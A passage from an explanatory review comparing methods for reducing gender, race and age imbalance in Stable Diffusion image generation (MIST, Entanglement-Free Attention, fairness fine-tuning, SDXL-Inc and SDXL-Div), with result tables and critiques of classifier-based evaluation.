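The first term makes the model respond more similarly to the two markers. The second keeps the weights close to their old values, and λ sets its strength. To correct several attributes, MIST sums the first term over all combinations, such as "a young female nurse" and "an old male nurse". After each round, CLIP labels 200 new images, and the editing stops once the groups are about equal.

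The results are strong for gender alone. Yesiltepe and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 35 occupations and generated 1,000 images for each. Their bias score, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone has the same gender, fell from 0.86 to 0.14 on average, equivalent to going from a 93–7 split to a 57–43 split. UCE, an older method that edits the same layers, reached 0.28.

The evidence for combinations is weaker. The researchers show charts based on 500 images for combinations such as gender and race, or gender, race and age, and report roughly equal groups in most cases. But they urge caution about the results for gender and race because CLIP is known to have racial biases. CLIP also determined when editing stopped, so any bias in its labels would affect both the correction and the score.

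The equation makes the model respond similarly to "a nurse" and "a female nurse", which could also make it less likely to obey a user who asks for a female nurse. The effect might be small because the token for "female" would still be in the prompt, but it would be easy to measure.

### Keeping the rest of the picture unchanged

Park and colleagues designed Entanglement-Free Attention to change the person without changing the house, clothes or background. It leaves the original weights alone and adds a small network to some of the cross-attention layers. For each patch of the unfinished image, this network predicts how much attention to give to an added description, such as "an Indian-race female person":

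softmax([QKᵀ / √d, A]) · [V, V_new].

This is the usual attention formula with extra entries. *A* contains the predicted attention scores, and V_new contains the values for the added description. A patch of someone's face can give the description a high weight while a patch of wall gives it almost none.

To train the network, the researchers generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each of the eight combinations of two genders and four races. Software marked which parts of each image showed a person. In half of the training task, the prompt already matched the person in the image, and the researchers penalised any extra attention. In the other half, the prompt named a different group, and the network had to restore the original person. A further penalty discouraged changes outside the person's outline. To generate a new picture, a program picks one of the eight combinations with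 equal probability and needs no outline.

The main test covered 36 occupations, with 160 images for each. The deviation ratio in the table is the largest gap between any group's share and an equal share, rescaled so that 0 means all groups have equal shares and 1 means everyone belongs to one group. PSNR compares the pixels outside the person with those in the original image, and DINO compares the overall content. The researchers also calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the original and corrected models for prompts that involved no people, where a correction should change nothing.

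| Method | Deviation ratio (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) | DINO (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| UCE | 0.16 | 19.84 | 0.702 | 6.57 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.16 | 16.91 | 0.466 | 41.65 |
| Entanglement-Free Attention | 0.03 | 25.58 | 0.853 | 0.45 |

Interpret Diffusion adds the same learned change to every part of the image, which probably explains why it disturbs the background most. Entanglement-Free Attention did better on every measure. Its advantage in balance also held when the prompts included a workplace, with imbalance falling from 0.50 to 0.05.

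A ratio of 0.03 is better than the roughly 0.05 that random choice would normally give with 160 images and eight equally likely groups, so the test probably used nearly equal numbers of each combination. The score is therefore mostly evidence that the model followed the chosen description. This is still important, because many prompt-based corrections fail at this step.

Leaving the background alone also prevents the correction from creating new links between group and background. Since the program chooses a group without using the rest of the picture, each group gets the same mix of houses and workplaces on average. But existing skews in other attributes remain. If nearly all the original athletes were young, a correction for gender and race would leave them young.

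Adding age as a third attribute solves that problem but changes the pictures more. The deviation ratio across all 16 combinations fell from 0.45 to 0.05. PSNR fell from 32.52 when Park and colleagues corrected only gender to 25.58 for gender and race, and 24.69 for all three. The three-attribute version added 9.4% to the model's size and about 0.3 seconds to each image. The method worked less well when the original model drew an unclear face, because the network could not identify where to make the change.

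### Training towards a target distribution

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2024) retrain part of the model to produce the target proportions by itself. During training, the model generates a batch of images and a classifier estimates the gender and race of each face. The program then finds the smallest set of changes that would give the batch the target proportions. Suppose eight of ten faces look male and the target is an even split. The smallest change is to alter the three male faces that the classifier scores as least clearly male.

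The program averages this calculation over many randomly drawn targets and ignores faces whose assignment is uncertain, so small batches don't have to match the target exactly. It then adjusts the model's weights to move the selected faces towards their assigned groups. Other penalties keep the images similar to the originals and the faces similar to photographs of real people.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Their bias score is the difference between two groups' shares, averaged over every pair of groups. Its maximum is 1 for two genders, 0.5 for four races and 0.25 for the eight combinations of the two, so the columns below have different scales.

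| Attributes corrected | Gender bias | Racial bias | Bias across combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Correcting both attributes gave the best result in every column, including a better gender balance than correcting gender alone. A gender score of 0.16 means an average split of 58–42. Even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.03 on the eight combinations with the 160 images the researchers used, so 0.06 is close to the best possible result.

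Correcting race alone seems to have made the gender balance worse, but the evidence is weak because the scores varied widely between the 50 occupations, and the rise from 0.67 to 0.74 could be due to chance. The four racial groups are also broad. Shen and colleagues combined White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one group because their classifiers separated them poorly, so the four groups could have equal shares even if no Middle Eastern people appeared.

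A correction may need to include a third attribute, such as age. Older people (about 40 or older) made up 20.2% of the people in the original images but only 14.7% after the correction for gender and race. This drop is also within the range of chance, but it is the kind of side effect to expect from a model that links age with the other attributes. The researchers then set a target of 25% older people within every combination of gender and race, so that the model could not meet the target with, for example, only young white women and old Black men. After this correction, 24.8% of the people were older, with no loss of balance in gender or race.

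The correction was less effective on prompts unlike those in training. On a more varied set of 40 prompts from web captions, the score across combinations fell only from 0.19 to 0.14. When Park and colleagues tested the method with their own occupational prompts, the deviation ratio fell from 0.56 to 0.24, but the method still left more imbalance than UCE.

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues broadened the training by adding prompts about sports, personal descriptions and more detailed scenes. For sports that the model had not seen in training, gender bias fell from 0.56 to 0.37, equivalent to the majority gender's share falling from 78% to about 69%. The bias score across combinations of attributes fell from 0.19 to 0.08. But this version of the model seemed more likely to generate people with a blend of male and female features.

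The results also depend on which part of the model is retrained. Retraining the generative backbone sometimes produced faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and people saw as the other. The model had learned to produce images that got the intended label, instead of changing the person's appearance. Skin texture also got worse. Retraining the text encoder caused fewer of these problems, and the researchers recommend trying that first.

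### A separate set of weights for each group

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* proposes SDXL-Inc as its main correction. SDXL-Inc uses a separate small set of additional weights for each of 12 combinations of six races and two genders, so no one model has to learn all the proportions. The researchers trained each set on pictures of people from that group in 21 professions, which they generated with Stable Diffusion XL.

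The prompts that generated the training pictures named the race and gender, but the training captions left them out. Given "a photo of a doctor", one set of weights therefore produces an Indian woman, another a Black man, and so on. For each new picture, SDXL-Inc picks one of the 12 sets at random, in proportions the user sets.

Across 10,000 pictures of "a person", men and women appeared equally often, and the six racial groups appeared almost equally often. The correction also worked for professions and descriptions that were not in the training pictures, such as "firefighter" and "intelligent". Users set the proportions by choosing among weights, so they can change the target without retraining the model.

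SDXL-Inc learned what each group looks like entirely from pictures generated by the original model. If that model gives nearly every Middle Eastern man a beard, nearly every Middle Eastern man in the training pictures will have one too. Balancing the groups can make Middle Eastern men more common without making their appearance more varied. It could even make the stereotype more visible, since more pictures would show it. Entanglement-Free Attention has the same limitation, because its training images also came from the model it was correcting.

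### The costs of adding more attributes

Each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. SDXL-Inc needs 12 sets of weights for six races and two genders, and adding three age bands would raise this to 36. Entanglement-Free Attention shares most of its added network between groups, but at 1,000 training images per combination, the same 36 groups would need 36,000 images. Prompt sampling doesn't require this training, but every method becomes harder to check as the number of groups grows. Researchers would need 720 images for each prompt to find an average of 20 people in each of 36 equally common groups, and more if some groups remained rare.

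A correction also makes the model draw rare groups more often, so users have more chances to see flaws in how it draws them. Smith and colleagues argue that some of these flaws may arise in the component that compresses and expands images. It learns to preserve features common in its training data, so it may lose details of less common skin tones, faces or cultural objects. If so, none of these methods would restore those details, because they all leave that component unchanged. The argument is plausible, but comparing real photographs before and after compression, group by group, would test it better than judging generated pictures.

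Classifier errors can make an unbalanced result look balanced. Suppose a classifier labels every man correctly but mistakes 20% of women in one ethnic group for men. A correction that continues until 50% of that group's images are classified as women would produce 62.5% women, because 80% of 62.5 is 50. If the errors differ between ethnic groups, equal measured shares of women would hide a real difference between the groups, which a joint correction is supposed to remove.

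The risk is greatest when the same system guides a correction and scores it, as CLIP does for MIST. Entanglement-Free Attention has a similar weakness because it uses CLIP's text encoder to describe each group and a CLIP classifier to count the results. Shen and colleagues trained separate classifiers for evaluation, which reduces the problem but may not remove it if the two sets of classifiers make similar mistakes.

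### Would more photographs work better?

If a shortage of images causes the problem, collecting more images of rare groups seems the obvious solution, but none of the comparisons above includes it. Smith and colleagues note that retraining a model is often too expensive and that selecting the training data carefully may make the model less capable in general. These concerns justify looking for cheaper methods, but they don't show that the cheaper methods work better.

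The closest test is SDXL-Div, a second model from *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. The researchers trained additional weights for Stable Diffusion XL on about 16,000 real photographs from Flickr, including 1,551 of Middle Eastern people. Each caption named the person's race, using a label from a classifier.

The faces within every racial group became more varied. The average similarity between faces, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern people and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latino people. The measure uses the researchers' own race classifier, so it may miss some kinds of variety, but the change is large. The method also took far fewer photographs than training a new model would, which weakens the objection that real data is too expensive.

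The study did not compare how well SDXL-Div and SDXL-Inc balanced gender and race. SDXL-Div's captions named race but not gender, so its gender mix within each group could follow that of the Flickr photographs. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on real photographs and one on generated images, with equal numbers for each combination of gender and ethnicity. Researchers could then prompt both with "a South Asian athlete" and measure the share of women and how varied the athletes look. Real photographs would probably produce more variety. They may have no advantage in the share of women, because a program that chooses the gender before generation can control that.
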